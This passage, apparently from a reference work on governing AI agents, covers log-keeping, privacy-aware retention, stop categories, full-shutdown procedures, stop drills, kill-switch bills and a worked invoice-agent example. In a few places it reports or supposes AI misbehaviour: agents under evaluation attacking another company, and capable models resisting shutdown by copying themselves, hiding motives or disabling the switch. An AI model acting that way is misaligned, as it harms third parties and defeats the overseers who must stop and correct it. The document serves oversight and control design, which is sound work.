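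The other draft, the European prEN 18229-1, is further behind. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. The European draft matters more in law because the EU intends to recognise it under the AI Act, and a provider that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises both. The 2025 draft of the international standard calls for log entries during routine operation, when automated monitoring runs a check, and when a person intervenes. The entries cover errors and how the system handled them, time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft prescribes no format, which suits a standard that applies to systems as different as medical scanners and chatbots. However, this leaves each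 deployer to decide what counts as the start of a run. A status record for a dormant agent would fit best under automated monitoring.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, covering agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would give agents, and in effect their providers, duties that include "maintaining real-time auditable records". Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, and NIST would select or develop protocols for verifying what an agent did. The bill was still with a Senate committee when the firm described it.

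"Real-time" specifies how soon an entry must exist, but not whether the records must cover a dormant shopping agent that still has the user's card details, or how long anyone must keep those records. The same bill would stop providers from retaining user data for advertising or unrelated commercial purposes, so a provider would have to keep its audit records separate from the data it uses to sell things.

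### More detail for riskier agents

Storage is rarely the main cost of logging. The median Copilot session had 15 model calls, and the median call sent 68,000 tokens. At roughly four characters a token, a log that stores every call in full needs about 4 megabytes for a session of that size. With 100 sessions a day, six months of logs come to about 75 gigabytes. Most of that is earlier conversation resent with each call, so a log that stores only the new text at each step might need a tenth as much.

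Privacy is the harder problem. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents act for people in most parts of life, a record of what the agents do is nearly a record of what the people do. The repair agent's full log would contain tenants' illnesses, debts and holiday dates, all exposed to anyone who broke into it. EU data protection law applies to such logs in full. The deployer of a high-risk system can cite the six-month minimum, which datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. If the association's agent isn't high-risk, the association has to justify its retention period without that minimum.

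The association can reduce the conflict by storing the log's framework separately from its content. The framework consists of times, run numbers, credential numbers and hashes, which are enough to establish when the agent was active. The content is the text of messages and results. If the hash chain covers only the framework, the association can delete a tenant's message without breaking the chain. Someone could still work out a short deleted text, such as a phone number, by testing guesses against its hash, so the software should add a random value to the text before hashing and delete that value together with the text. After that, no one can use the hash to check whether a copy the tenant kept is genuine. The framework still needs protection because it shows, for example, when the housing manager was at her desk.

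Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more detail about riskier agents. The scheme below applies that idea to the four risk grades. Both the scheme and the grades are this reference's own synthesis, and the figures are examples.

| Grade | Recorded for each run | Status record | Latest hash sent outside | Content kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening and closing events, credential, names of tools | None | Never | No content |
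| 2 | Minimum set, without the text of tool calls and results | Daily | Weekly | No content |
| 3 | Minimum set, with the text of tool calls and results | Every 15 minutes | Daily | Six months |
| 4 | As grade 3, plus everything sent to and from the model | Every minute | Hourly | One year |

At every grade, the association would keep the framework until date K. For a high-risk system, Article 26 would override any shorter period for the logs the system generates.

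Under this scheme, the agents with the most detailed logs also tend to have the most sensitive ones, because an agent often gets a high grade for being able to open many people's accounts. Limiting who can read the content helps more than recording less of it. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each reader the least detail and the fewest records that the task requires, and identifiable data only for a compelling reason. An inspector who wants to know whether the repair agent was active on Saturday night needs only the framework. If it shows that the agent ran at 2:10 and wrote to two tenants, she can ask for the text of those two messages, and the association can keep the rest of the mailbox closed.

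## Shutdown: what has to stop, and when it has stopped

At 2:10 on a Saturday night, the repair agent starts sending one tenant's messages to another, and the manager on call wants it stopped. A shutdown rule for this case needs to define the period in which someone must be able to stop the agent and the state in which it counts as stopped.

A working stop control should be available for as long as the agent could do anything, from its first credential until it is stopped in the strict sense, with nothing running, armed, valid or pending. If the rule required the control only "while the agent is operating", and "operating" meant that a run is open, the association could switch it off at 2:05, although the next email would start the agent five minutes later. Keeping an unused stop control available costs little, so this requirement can apply at every risk grade. Having someone awake to use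 it is expensive, so how quickly a person must be able to reach it can depend on the grade, perhaps within a few minutes at grade 4 and by the next working day at grade 1.

The definition of "stopped" matters just as much. If an agent counts as stopped once its main loop ends, the association has complied by 2:11, even if a sub-agent keeps writing to tenants until morning.

### One run, one agent, a fleet or a model

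"Stop the AI" can refer to at least four different things.

| What the order covers | What has to end | Who can end it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | That execution of the loop, its sub-agents and its tool jobs | The deployer | The triggers, so the next email starts a new run |
| One agent | All its runs and copies, its triggers and its credentials | The deployer | The deployer's other agents |
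| A deployer's whole fleet | Every agent the deployer operates | The deployer; the model's supplier can cut off the model by suspending the deployer's account | Other organisations' agents on the same model |
| A model everywhere | Every call to the model, for every customer | The supplier, for the copies it controls | Harnesses, credentials and scripts, as well as copies of the model that others have downloaded |

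Copies are the main difficulty in stopping a single agent. If the association runs ten copies and the manager stops only the one whose message she saw, the nine still running may have the same fault. An order to stop an agent should therefore cover every process that uses its credentials or loads its standing instructions and memory. If the ten copies share a credential, revoking it cuts them all off at once, but it misses an eleventh copy with a different login. The deployer also needs a list of where the harness is installed to find such copies.

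The opposite problem arises if ten unrelated agents share one service account. Revoking that account to stop the repair agent also stops the agent that pays the plumbers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The usual reason for this advice is to trace who did what, but separate identities also let a deployer stop one agent without stopping the rest.

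Shutting down a model everywhere can still leave every agent built on it in service, because the deployers own the harness, the credentials and the triggers, and a harness can call another company's model instead.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They also work for agents if "power" in their definitions means the ability to act.

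| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or drops to rest | The deployer cuts the agent's network, model and credentials at once, wherever it is in its task |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest, then cut the power | The harness completes or undoes the current step and starts no new one; the deployer then cuts everything off |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | The harness pauses the agent, whose credentials and triggers stay in place |

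Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The same restriction makes sense for agents. A category 2 stop is useful while someone checks an odd-looking order, but it should never satisfy a duty to shut down, because a paused agent with valid credentials is only waiting or dormant. Under the same standard, releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. An agent should likewise stay off until a named person lifts the shutdown order, even if new emails arrive in the meantime.

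A category 0 stop can do more harm than a category 1 stop. A crane that loses power needs brakes to keep it from dropping its load, and an agent that loses its credentials halfway through moving a database may leave records in neither the old system nor the new one. A rough comparison helps to choose between them. A controlled stop is better if

h × t < D

- h is the harm the agent could still do per minute during the controlled stop.
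- t is the number of minutes a controlled stop takes.
- D is the extra damage from halting in the middle of a step.

Suppose the repair agent is ordering the same £200 pump ten times a minute, and a controlled stop would take three minutes. Those three minutes could cost another £6,000. An abrupt stop would leave one repair half recorded, which a clerk can put right for £50, so the manager should stop the agent abruptly. Now suppose another agent is moving 4,000 tenants' records and has started to label flats as houses. Three more minutes might add £15 of corrections, while a stop in mid-batch could cost a day's work, say £300, so the controlled stop is better.

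The manager may not know what h is. If an attacker has taken over the agent, the attacker can use the three minutes allowed for finishing up. The harness should therefore carry out the controlled stop, rather than asking the model to wrap up. It should follow a short list of closing steps that the deployer wrote beforehand, such as completing a batch or reversing it. The stop also needs a time limit, after which the deployer cuts everything off even if the steps are unfinished. When someone suspects an attack and interrupting the agent could not make anything it is doing dangerous, it is safer to skip the controlled stop.

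### A full stop, step by step

At 2:14 the manager orders a full stop of the repair agent.

1. **Halt the runs.** The association first disables whatever restarts the agent after a crash, because otherwise the agent may be back within seconds. It then halts the main loop, every sub-agent and every tool job, including any script the agent wrote. The log records who gave the order and when.
2. **Disarm the triggers.** These include the inbox watcher, schedules, timers and replies the agent was waiting for. New emails go to a person. The association should also set aside the messages already in the queue, since one of them may have caused the fault and would start it again on the day the agent returns.
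3. **Revoke the credentials.** The issuer revokes every token that belongs to the agent and its sub-agents, and refuses requests for new ones. How soon this takes effect depends on the tokens' lifetimes and on how often each system checks for revocations.
4. **Cancel or trace the pending effects.** A member of staff cancels the pump order from her own account, as the agent's no longer works. Nobody can cancel an email that has already reached the wrong tenant, so staff list what it disclosed and tell the people concerned.
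5. **Confirm.** Someone checks the result in systems the agent doesn't control. The issuer should show no valid token, the scheduler no armed trigger and the model's supplier no new calls, and the parts supplier should refuse an old token if someone tries it.

The first three steps should happen together in a category 0 stop, but their order matters in a category 1 stop because the harness may need a valid credential to finish or reverse its last action.

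Ending an agent's own processes may not be enough to stop its activity. The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026, which formal guidance is due to replace, recommends that organisations always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants controls that can quickly restrict an agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from choosing a next action, but a script it left behind can keep sending emails until network access is cut too. Turner also reports the agency's warning that agents may find weaknesses in the technical controls around them, which is a good reason to have more than one way to cut them off.

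None of the five steps requires deleting anything. The association needs the logs, notes and saved conversations to find out what went wrong, and a stored file does nothing once no process can load it and no credential works.

A shutdown rule needs two deadlines. In this case the agent might be unable to act from 2:20 on Sunday morning, but it counts as stopped only on Tuesday, when the parts supplier confirms the cancellation. The order can't be cancelled within ten minutes, but allowing three days to revoke the credentials would be dangerous. The rule could require the first three steps within ten minutes and the fourth as soon as the outside systems allow, with a daily report on anything still pending.

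### Testing the stop before anyone needs it

The manager on call may not have the rights to revoke a token, or may not know where the inbox watcher runs. Earlier NCSC guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, advises organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. The agency's August advice suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Both precautions are sensible, and easier than dealing with the problem for the first time at 2:14.

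ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by Kiteworks, a data security software company with an interest in the result. Of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The figure suggests that most organisations don't know whether they could shut down an agent in real time. It doesn't mean that four out of five would fail, because an untested control may still work.

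The stand-down drill that Homeland Security News Wire proposes, a test of whether agents really stop when told to, would tell them. As a single check can miss a schedule or an order in transit, the drill needs some difficulties built in. For the repair agent, the association could:

- launch a sub-agent in a separate process and place a small order before the drill starts;
- schedule a harmless run for the following morning;
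- send the agent an email after the order to stop, and try one of its old tokens;
- look again after the longest interval between scheduled runs, which for some agents is a month.

The association should occasionally run the drill on the live agent, because a test copy has different credentials and triggers. It can do this at a quiet hour, using a controlled stop. It should test abrupt stops on a copy with invented tenants, at least until it knows what they break. It should also record how long each step takes, since those times show whether the deadlines in the rule are realistic.

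### What the laws and bills define

Legislators took up the subject of shutdown in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was evaluating for their skill at cyberattacks had attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Semafor reported the disclosure together with a new bill in the US Congress to require a "kill switch". The bill's text on its sponsor's website is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure, so the incident probably drew attention to the bill more than it shaped the wording. Later bills cite the incident.

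The European Union had adopted a stop requirement two years earlier. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This is closest to a category 1 stop, because a halt that leaves a database corrupted is hardly safe. But the Act defines neither "in use" nor "safe state". A provider could argue that the recruitment agent is not in use on a night when no applications arrive, and that a paused agent with valid credentials is in a safe state. The article applies from the same postponed dates as the logging duties.

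California came close to adopting a more specific rule in 2024. SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models, would have required that, before starting to train a covered model, developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This gave the duty an unusually clear starting point. The bill defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. This specified what had to stop, but the bill did not define "operation". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

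The federal bill of July 2026, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, goes into the most detail. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system or builds one into its own, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would review the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

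Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (the model's computation), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. In writing the rule, the department would have to consider a graduated approach, with measures such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

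If the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a company to take any of the four actions, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm compliance, which the department would then verify by audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaching the duties and $20 million a day for breaching the provisions on emergency orders. The larger sum is 4% of the minimum revenue that brings a company under the Act.

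The bill does not define "shut down" or "operates". It lists stopping inference and shutting down as separate actions, so shutting down presumably means something more, but a company and an inspector could reasonably disagree about what. The bill also does not mention the credentials of customers' agents. If a supplier stopped all inference at noon, a payment that the housing association's agent issued at 11:59 would still go through. The bill's measures include moving dependent operations to an earlier version of the model, which would even keep the agents running with the access they had before. That may be the right way to protect a hospital's booking system, but nobody should record it as a shutdown of the agents.

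Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, takes it to cover AI agents as well as models. The wording allows this reading because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI. In practice the duties would fall on large suppliers. The housing association would have none because it has no revenue from AI. A supplier could cut the association's agents off from the model by suspending the association's account, but it would still be up to the association to disarm the triggers, revoke the credentials and cancel the pump order.

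Covered incidents under the bill include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. All of these count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Arguably, a test ends when the agents leave the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't specify this. The July attack began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that its agents were still covered by the exception while they were attacking another company. A better exception would cover only effects that stay within the test environment.

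Three other proposals would set the period differently:

- **The AI Emergency Button Act.** Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, described his bill as requiring a kill switch in any advanced AI model that a company sells in the United States, with the company rather than the government in charge of using it. By that description, the ability has to exist from the sale, which would leave out a model that a company uses only internally.
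- **The Stop Rogue AI Act.** This bill would have NIST write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents, and would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards in. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would cover how to revoke an agent's access "at any time". That phrase avoids the need to define operation, and it includes dormant agents. It is also the only one of these proposals aimed mainly at the organisations whose networks the agents are on.
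- **The FRONTIER Act.** WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that this bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power could apply before a system has operated at all.

The table compares the measures that contain or describe a duty to be able to stop.

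| Measure | When the ability must exist | What has to stop | Does it define operation? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is "in use" | The system, in a safe state | No | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | Before training begins | Training, the model and its derivatives, if the developer controls them | No | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
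| AI Kill Switch Act | For as long as the company is covered | Inference, access or the whole system | No | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | From the sale of the model | An advanced model | Not in Kennedy's summary | Senate blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September 2026; a House bill of the same name followed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | "At any time" | The agent's access and actions | Not in the sponsors' summary | Sponsors announced its introduction on 9 September 2026 |

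Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the end of the session. Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's outlook, finds interest in both parties but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump has resisted measures that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and the accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary.

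The British government has so far concentrated on reporting and containing incidents. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, indicated that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would probably include AI provisions, particularly on disclosing incidents (TechRadar, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). He also promised work on how to contain incidents that involve agents (Professional Security, *Minister on AI, comment*).

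### Whether the law should require a kill switch

The best argument for a mandatory shutdown switch is that nobody can build one during an emergency. A company may also have little commercial reason to build and test one, since the people it would protect are often not its customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that a mandatory switch would shift trust from suppliers' claims to controls that other organisations can verify. That argument is persuasive only if somebody tests the switch against a definition of "stopped".

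Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed up his bill, objecting mainly to its breadth. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. Paul's objection has some force against a duty on every "advanced" model, but much less against Lieu's bill, with its thresholds of $100 million and $500 million. However, those thresholds would exempt a company with a very capable model and little revenue.

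Other critics doubt that a switch would work. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point writes in ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. She is right about models that anyone can download, and no duty on the developer can change that. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering only what the developer controlled. If a model runs only on its supplier's computers, the supplier can stop every call to it. The remaining difficulty is finding the agents' harnesses and credentials, which deployers can list in advance.

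Semafor raises the possibility that a capable model may resist shutdown by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. The Kill Switch Act treats such interference as an incident that justifies an order to shut the system down, but carrying out that order depends on the shutdown mechanism the system has just defeated. This is a reason to put the means of stopping an agent where it can't reach them, for instance with a separate credential issuer and in the network equipment. A drill in which the agent cooperates wouldn't show whether shutdown works on one that resists.

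The strongest objection may be the harm that using the switch could do. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt many businesses overnight, particularly if the authorities trigger it too readily or without clear standards. Smaller companies often depend on a single model. Lieu's bill partly addresses this with graduated measures, but its definition of loss of control covers any pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. An agent that orders live fish for a vending machine might qualify. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown in such a case, but the company would still have to report it within 15 days.

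Deployers can reduce the damage from a shutdown they didn't choose by deciding beforehand what each agent should do when its model becomes unavailable. For the repair agent, a sensible default is for the harness to finish or reverse the current step without the model, forward new emails to staff and let the agent's credentials lapse. Switching automatically to another supplier's model would allow repairs to continue, but if the authorities had ordered the shutdown because agents were misbehaving, a person should approve the switch first.

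## A worked example: one day of an agent that pays invoices

Different definitions of "active" can lead to very different conclusions about when an agent was active, even when nobody disputes the facts. In this invented case, the housing association has a second agent, which pays its contractors.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | The agent's credential becomes valid, and the agent wakes for the first time |
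| 10:00 to 10:12 | A run finds an invoice and, at 10:09, sends the bank a payment |
| 15:00 to 15:18 | A run checks contractors' statements and, at 15:14, starts a sub-agent |
| 15:14 to 15:40 | The sub-agent writes to contractors about missing details |
| 15:50 | A clerk sees that the 10:09 payment is a duplicate |
| 16:00 | The payment settles, and the agent wakes again |
| 18:00 | The agent wakes for the last time that day |
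| 20:00 | The credential expires; it renews automatically the next morning |

The agent wakes 21 times, every 30 minutes from 08:00 to 18:00. On 19 of these occasions, it finds nothing to do and runs for 20 seconds. The schedule stays enabled overnight.

The figures are made up, but the pattern is realistic. OpenClaw, agent software that people can message through apps such as WhatsApp, wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default, day and night. A user can limit this to "active hours", but that setting restricts only the scheduled wake-ups, so it does not define a legal active period. The end time is also exclusive, so a window from 08:00 to 18:00 would leave out the 18:00 wake-up and give 20 a day instead of 21.

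### Four answers from the same records

| The agent is active while | Calculation | Active time |
|---|---|---|
| Something is executing | 12 min + 40 min + (18 × 20 s) | 58 minutes |
| A payment is open | 10:09 to 16:00 | 5 hours 51 minutes |
| Its credential is valid | 08:00 to 20:00 | 12 hours |
| A trigger could start it | Midnight to midnight | 24 hours |

The 40-minute period starts with the afternoon run at 15:00 and ends when its sub-agent finishes at 15:40. The empty wake-up at 15:30 falls within this period, so only 18 of the 19 empty wake-ups add time, and 18 × 20 seconds is 6 minutes. Adding every duration would give 12 + 18 + 26 minutes, plus 6 minutes 20 seconds of empty wake-ups, or 62 minutes 20 seconds. The interval formula gives a lower total because it counts overlapping time only once.

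The longest period is about 25 times the shortest, but a longer period can still leave out events an inspector needs to see. The payment-based period is six times as long as the executing time, yet it omits the nine minutes from 10:00 to 10:09 when the agent read the invoice and decided to pay it. A log that began with the payment would record the mistake without its cause. The credential-based period includes those nine minutes but omits the night. If someone edits the agent's standing instructions at 22:00, the change takes effect at 08:00 without further human involvement, and only the trigger-based definition counts the agent as active when the edit is made.

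### What an inactivity timeout does to the same day

Suppose instead that the agent counts as active from the start of any activity until it has been idle for a set time. With a ten-minute timeout, the day has 20 active periods. Each wake-up starts a new period except the one at 15:30, which falls within the period that began at 15:00. The periods total 4 hours 18 minutes, of which 58 minutes are execution and the rest is the ten idle minutes at the end of each period.

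With a 30-minute timeout there is only one period. An empty wake-up ends 29 minutes 40 seconds before the next wake-up starts, so the timeout does not run out until the evening, and the agent is active from 08:00 until just after 18:30. The change is abrupt, since a 29-minute timeout would still give 18 periods.

If a rule required someone to be on call during any active period longer than 30 minutes, a ten-minute timeout would mean cover only from 15:00 to 15:50, while a 30-minute timeout would mean cover all day for the same work. The timeout also determines whether the agent is still active when the clerk notices the duplicate at 15:50. A ten-minute timeout ends the active period in that same minute, but with AWS's default of 15 minutes it lasts until 15:55.

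Whether an agent counts as idle also depends on which events restart the clock. In OpenClaw, a session's idle time is counted from the last real message from a user or channel, and scheduled wake-ups do not restart the count. This rule makes sense for deciding when to start a fresh conversation, but nobody writes to the invoice agent, so under this rule it could count as idle all day, including at 10:09.

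### Ten minutes before the payment settles

Nothing is executing at 15:50. Suppose the association's rule attaches the duties on permissions, logging and shutdown to a single active period. The table shows what each definition of that period would then require.

| Definition | Is the agent active at 15:50? | Duties that apply | What would close the period before 16:00 | What that leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
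| Something is executing | No | None until the next wake-up | Nothing; it is already closed | The payment, the credential and the schedule |
| A payment is open | Yes, until 16:00 | All three | Cancelling the payment | The agent wakes at 16:00 with a valid credential |
| Its credential is valid | Yes, until 20:00 | All three | Revoking the credential | The payment settles, and the agent gets a new credential in the morning |
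| A trigger could start it | Yes | All three | Disarming the schedule | The payment settles, and the credential works until 20:00 |

If the agent counts as active only while it executes, no duties apply during the only ten minutes when anyone could still prevent the loss. Under each of the other three definitions, the duties apply, but a deployer could end the active period by dealing with one problem and ignoring the other two. The clerk needs to deal with all three by 16:00.

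A full stop normally deals with credentials before pending effects. Here the payment has a deadline, so the clerk should contact the bank first while a colleague disarms the schedule. Pausing the schedule is enough to prevent the 16:00 run, but a pause alone shouldn't satisfy a shutdown duty. The Hermes agent described in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* has separate commands to pause a schedule and to clear it, and a single command resumes a paused schedule.

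Whether the bank has to cancel the payment depends on the law that applies. Under *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a section of New York's commercial code, a cancellation takes effect if the bank receives it in time to have a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. The bank may well have accepted a 10:09 order long before 15:50. After it accepts, cancellation requires its agreement or a payment system rule that allows it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, cancellation is possible only in particular cases, such as unauthorised payments and certain mistakes, including duplicates. The association could have to cover its bank's losses and expenses, including legal fees, even if the cancellation fails.

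The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) is stricter. A customer generally can't revoke a payment order once the customer's own bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. The association would therefore have lost its right to cancel at about 10:09, nearly six hours before settlement. However, if the customer and the bank have agreed to make a payment on a particular later day, the customer can revoke it until the end of the business day before. If the agent had dated the payment for the following day, the clerk could have cancelled it at 15:50 without asking permission. A one-day delay on agents' payments might prevent more losses than any definition of "active". The directive is due for replacement. *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, says that countries would have 21 months to apply the new directive under the agreed texts.

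Under the New York provision, if the association and its bank have agreed on a security procedure, a cancellation has no effect until it passes that procedure or the bank agrees to it. If the agent's credential is the only one that can pass the procedure, revoking that credential at 15:51 could leave the clerk unable to cancel at 15:52. To avoid this, a person needs a separate login with the power to cancel.

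The credential is the remaining problem. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so nobody can revoke it early. If the agent's credential is of this kind, it stays usable from 15:50 to 20:00, a period of 4 hours 10 minutes that includes five more wake-ups. A 15-minute credential would expire by 16:05 at the latest, provided the issuer refuses to renew it. The 16:00 run could still have five minutes in which to pay someone, so disarming the schedule matters even with short-lived credentials. If the issuer supplies these credentials only during runs, the last one was issued by 15:40 and expires by 15:55.

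Both lifetimes are available in practice. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, temporary credentials on Amazon's cloud can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, with a default of one hour. Customers can also revoke them early, but AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says this doesn't affect sessions started more than about 30 seconds later. If the association revoked the agent's sessions at 15:50, the agent could therefore start a new one at 16:00. To prevent this, the association also has to remove the permissions behind the credential. Such changes may take a few minutes to work, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, so one made at 15:58 may be too late to stop the 16:00 session.

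### The same day for an agent that may only draft payments

Now suppose that the agent may read invoices and save draft payments, but only a clerk can send payments to the bank. The day runs as before, except that at 10:09 the agent saves a draft. At 15:50 the clerk sees that it is a duplicate and deletes it. The only event at 16:00 is another wake-up.

The payment-based period never begins, because the agent never orders a payment. The credential-based and trigger-based definitions still give 12 and 24 hours, but for most of that time the worst the agent could do is start up and save another bad draft. It is therefore enough to count the agent as active only for the 58 minutes when something is executing. The association should log those runs and be able to halt them, but nobody needs to be on hand overnight. This is consistent with the graded scheme, which would place this agent at grade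 1 if it can see the data of no more than 100 people, and the paying agent at grade 3 or 4.

Revoking the agent's power to pay also helps more here than Osogami's proposed limit on how many actions it may take in a row, because a single payment caused the problem.

The shorter period is safe only if the agent's permissions prevent it from paying, because the model could fail to follow an instruction not to pay. AWS, for example, lets a deployer issue temporary credentials with fewer permissions than the role behind them, but never more. The agent must also be unable to change contractors' stored bank details. If it could, a wrong account number saved at 10:09 might misdirect a payment that the clerk sends the following week, long after the 58 minutes are over.

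The clerk also has to check the drafts. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document, would require suppliers to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output. If the clerk approves 40 drafts in two minutes, or three seconds each, the agent is in practice making the payments, and the association should treat it as the paying agent whatever its permissions.

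Even a careful clerk may approve a duplicate. If she does so at 10:20 and notices at 15:50, she has the same ten minutes to call the bank. But she sent that payment herself, so the association's ordinary controls on staff payments should cover it without a special definition for the agent.

### A model clause for each duty

The European Commission's model clauses clearly define the period in which the supplier's system must comply with the requirements. It runs from "Delivery", when the supplier tells the buyer that the system is ready for use, until the contract ends, and both events leave a record. For human oversight, however, the clauses repeat the AI Act's undefined phrase "in use", which for this agent could mean 58 minutes or 24 hours. The agent probably isn't high-risk, in which case its buyer can start from the lighter version described in the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual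 clauses*.

Clauses from SCL, a British technology-law group, require a circuit-breaker that can stop the AI and a return to an earlier version if the AI malfunctions. But Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that most of the SCL obligations depend on "Good Industry Practice". Few practices for agents are settled enough to guide a clerk who must decide what to do at 15:50.

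We wrote the clauses below for the invoice-paying agent, and the figures in them are examples. A "run" includes any sub-agent it starts.

1. **Permissions.** The agent may hold a credential only while a run is open. Each credential permits only what that run needs and expires within 15 minutes. The issuer renews it only after checking that the run is still open and that nobody has ordered the agent to stop, and revokes it when the run closes. The model never receives the credential.
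2. **Logging.** The deployer records every run from its trigger to its close, even if it finds no work, and every payment from the order to settlement or cancellation. Every 15 minutes, day and night, a program outside the agent records whether a run is open, which triggers are armed and which credentials are valid. The deployer keeps a run's records until six months after the run has closed, its payments have settled or been cancelled, and another run has last used its notes.
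3. **Shutdown.** From the agent's first credential until it has stopped, a named person must be able to stop it. After a stop order, the deployer immediately asks the bank to cancel every unsettled payment. Within ten minutes, or before the next scheduled run if that is sooner, it halts all runs, disarms all triggers, revokes all credentials and blocks their renewal. The agent has stopped when no run is open, no trigger is armed, no credential is valid and no payment is pending.

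The permissions clause is in line with *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of technical guidance for the internet. The draft recommends short-lived credentials, requires each one to have an expiry time, and bars the model from accessing them. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor, so a contract that cites this guidance should name the newer document.

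Under the logging clause, the invented day would produce records of 21 scheduled runs, a sub-agent and a payment, along with 96 brief status records. The clause covers runs that find nothing to do because software may hide them. For example, OpenClaw's chat history omits scheduled prompts and replies that report nothing to do, but the underlying transcript can still contain them, so an inspector should ask for the transcript.

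The clauses also make each other easier to follow. Under the permissions clause the agent has no credential at night, so the named person doesn't have to stay awake. She only has to be reachable before the 08:00 run.

### Signs that a definition is failing

Anyone who applies a definition can look for these signs in a few weeks of records:

- Someone discovers a harmful action while there is still time to reverse it, but the agent counts as inactive and nobody has a duty to act.
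- Two people calculate the active time from the same records and get different answers.
- A new setting changes the active time although the agent does the same work, as when a timeout goes from 29 to 30 minutes.
- Every agent in the organisation is active for 24 hours a day, and staff have stopped treating the word as a reason to do anything.
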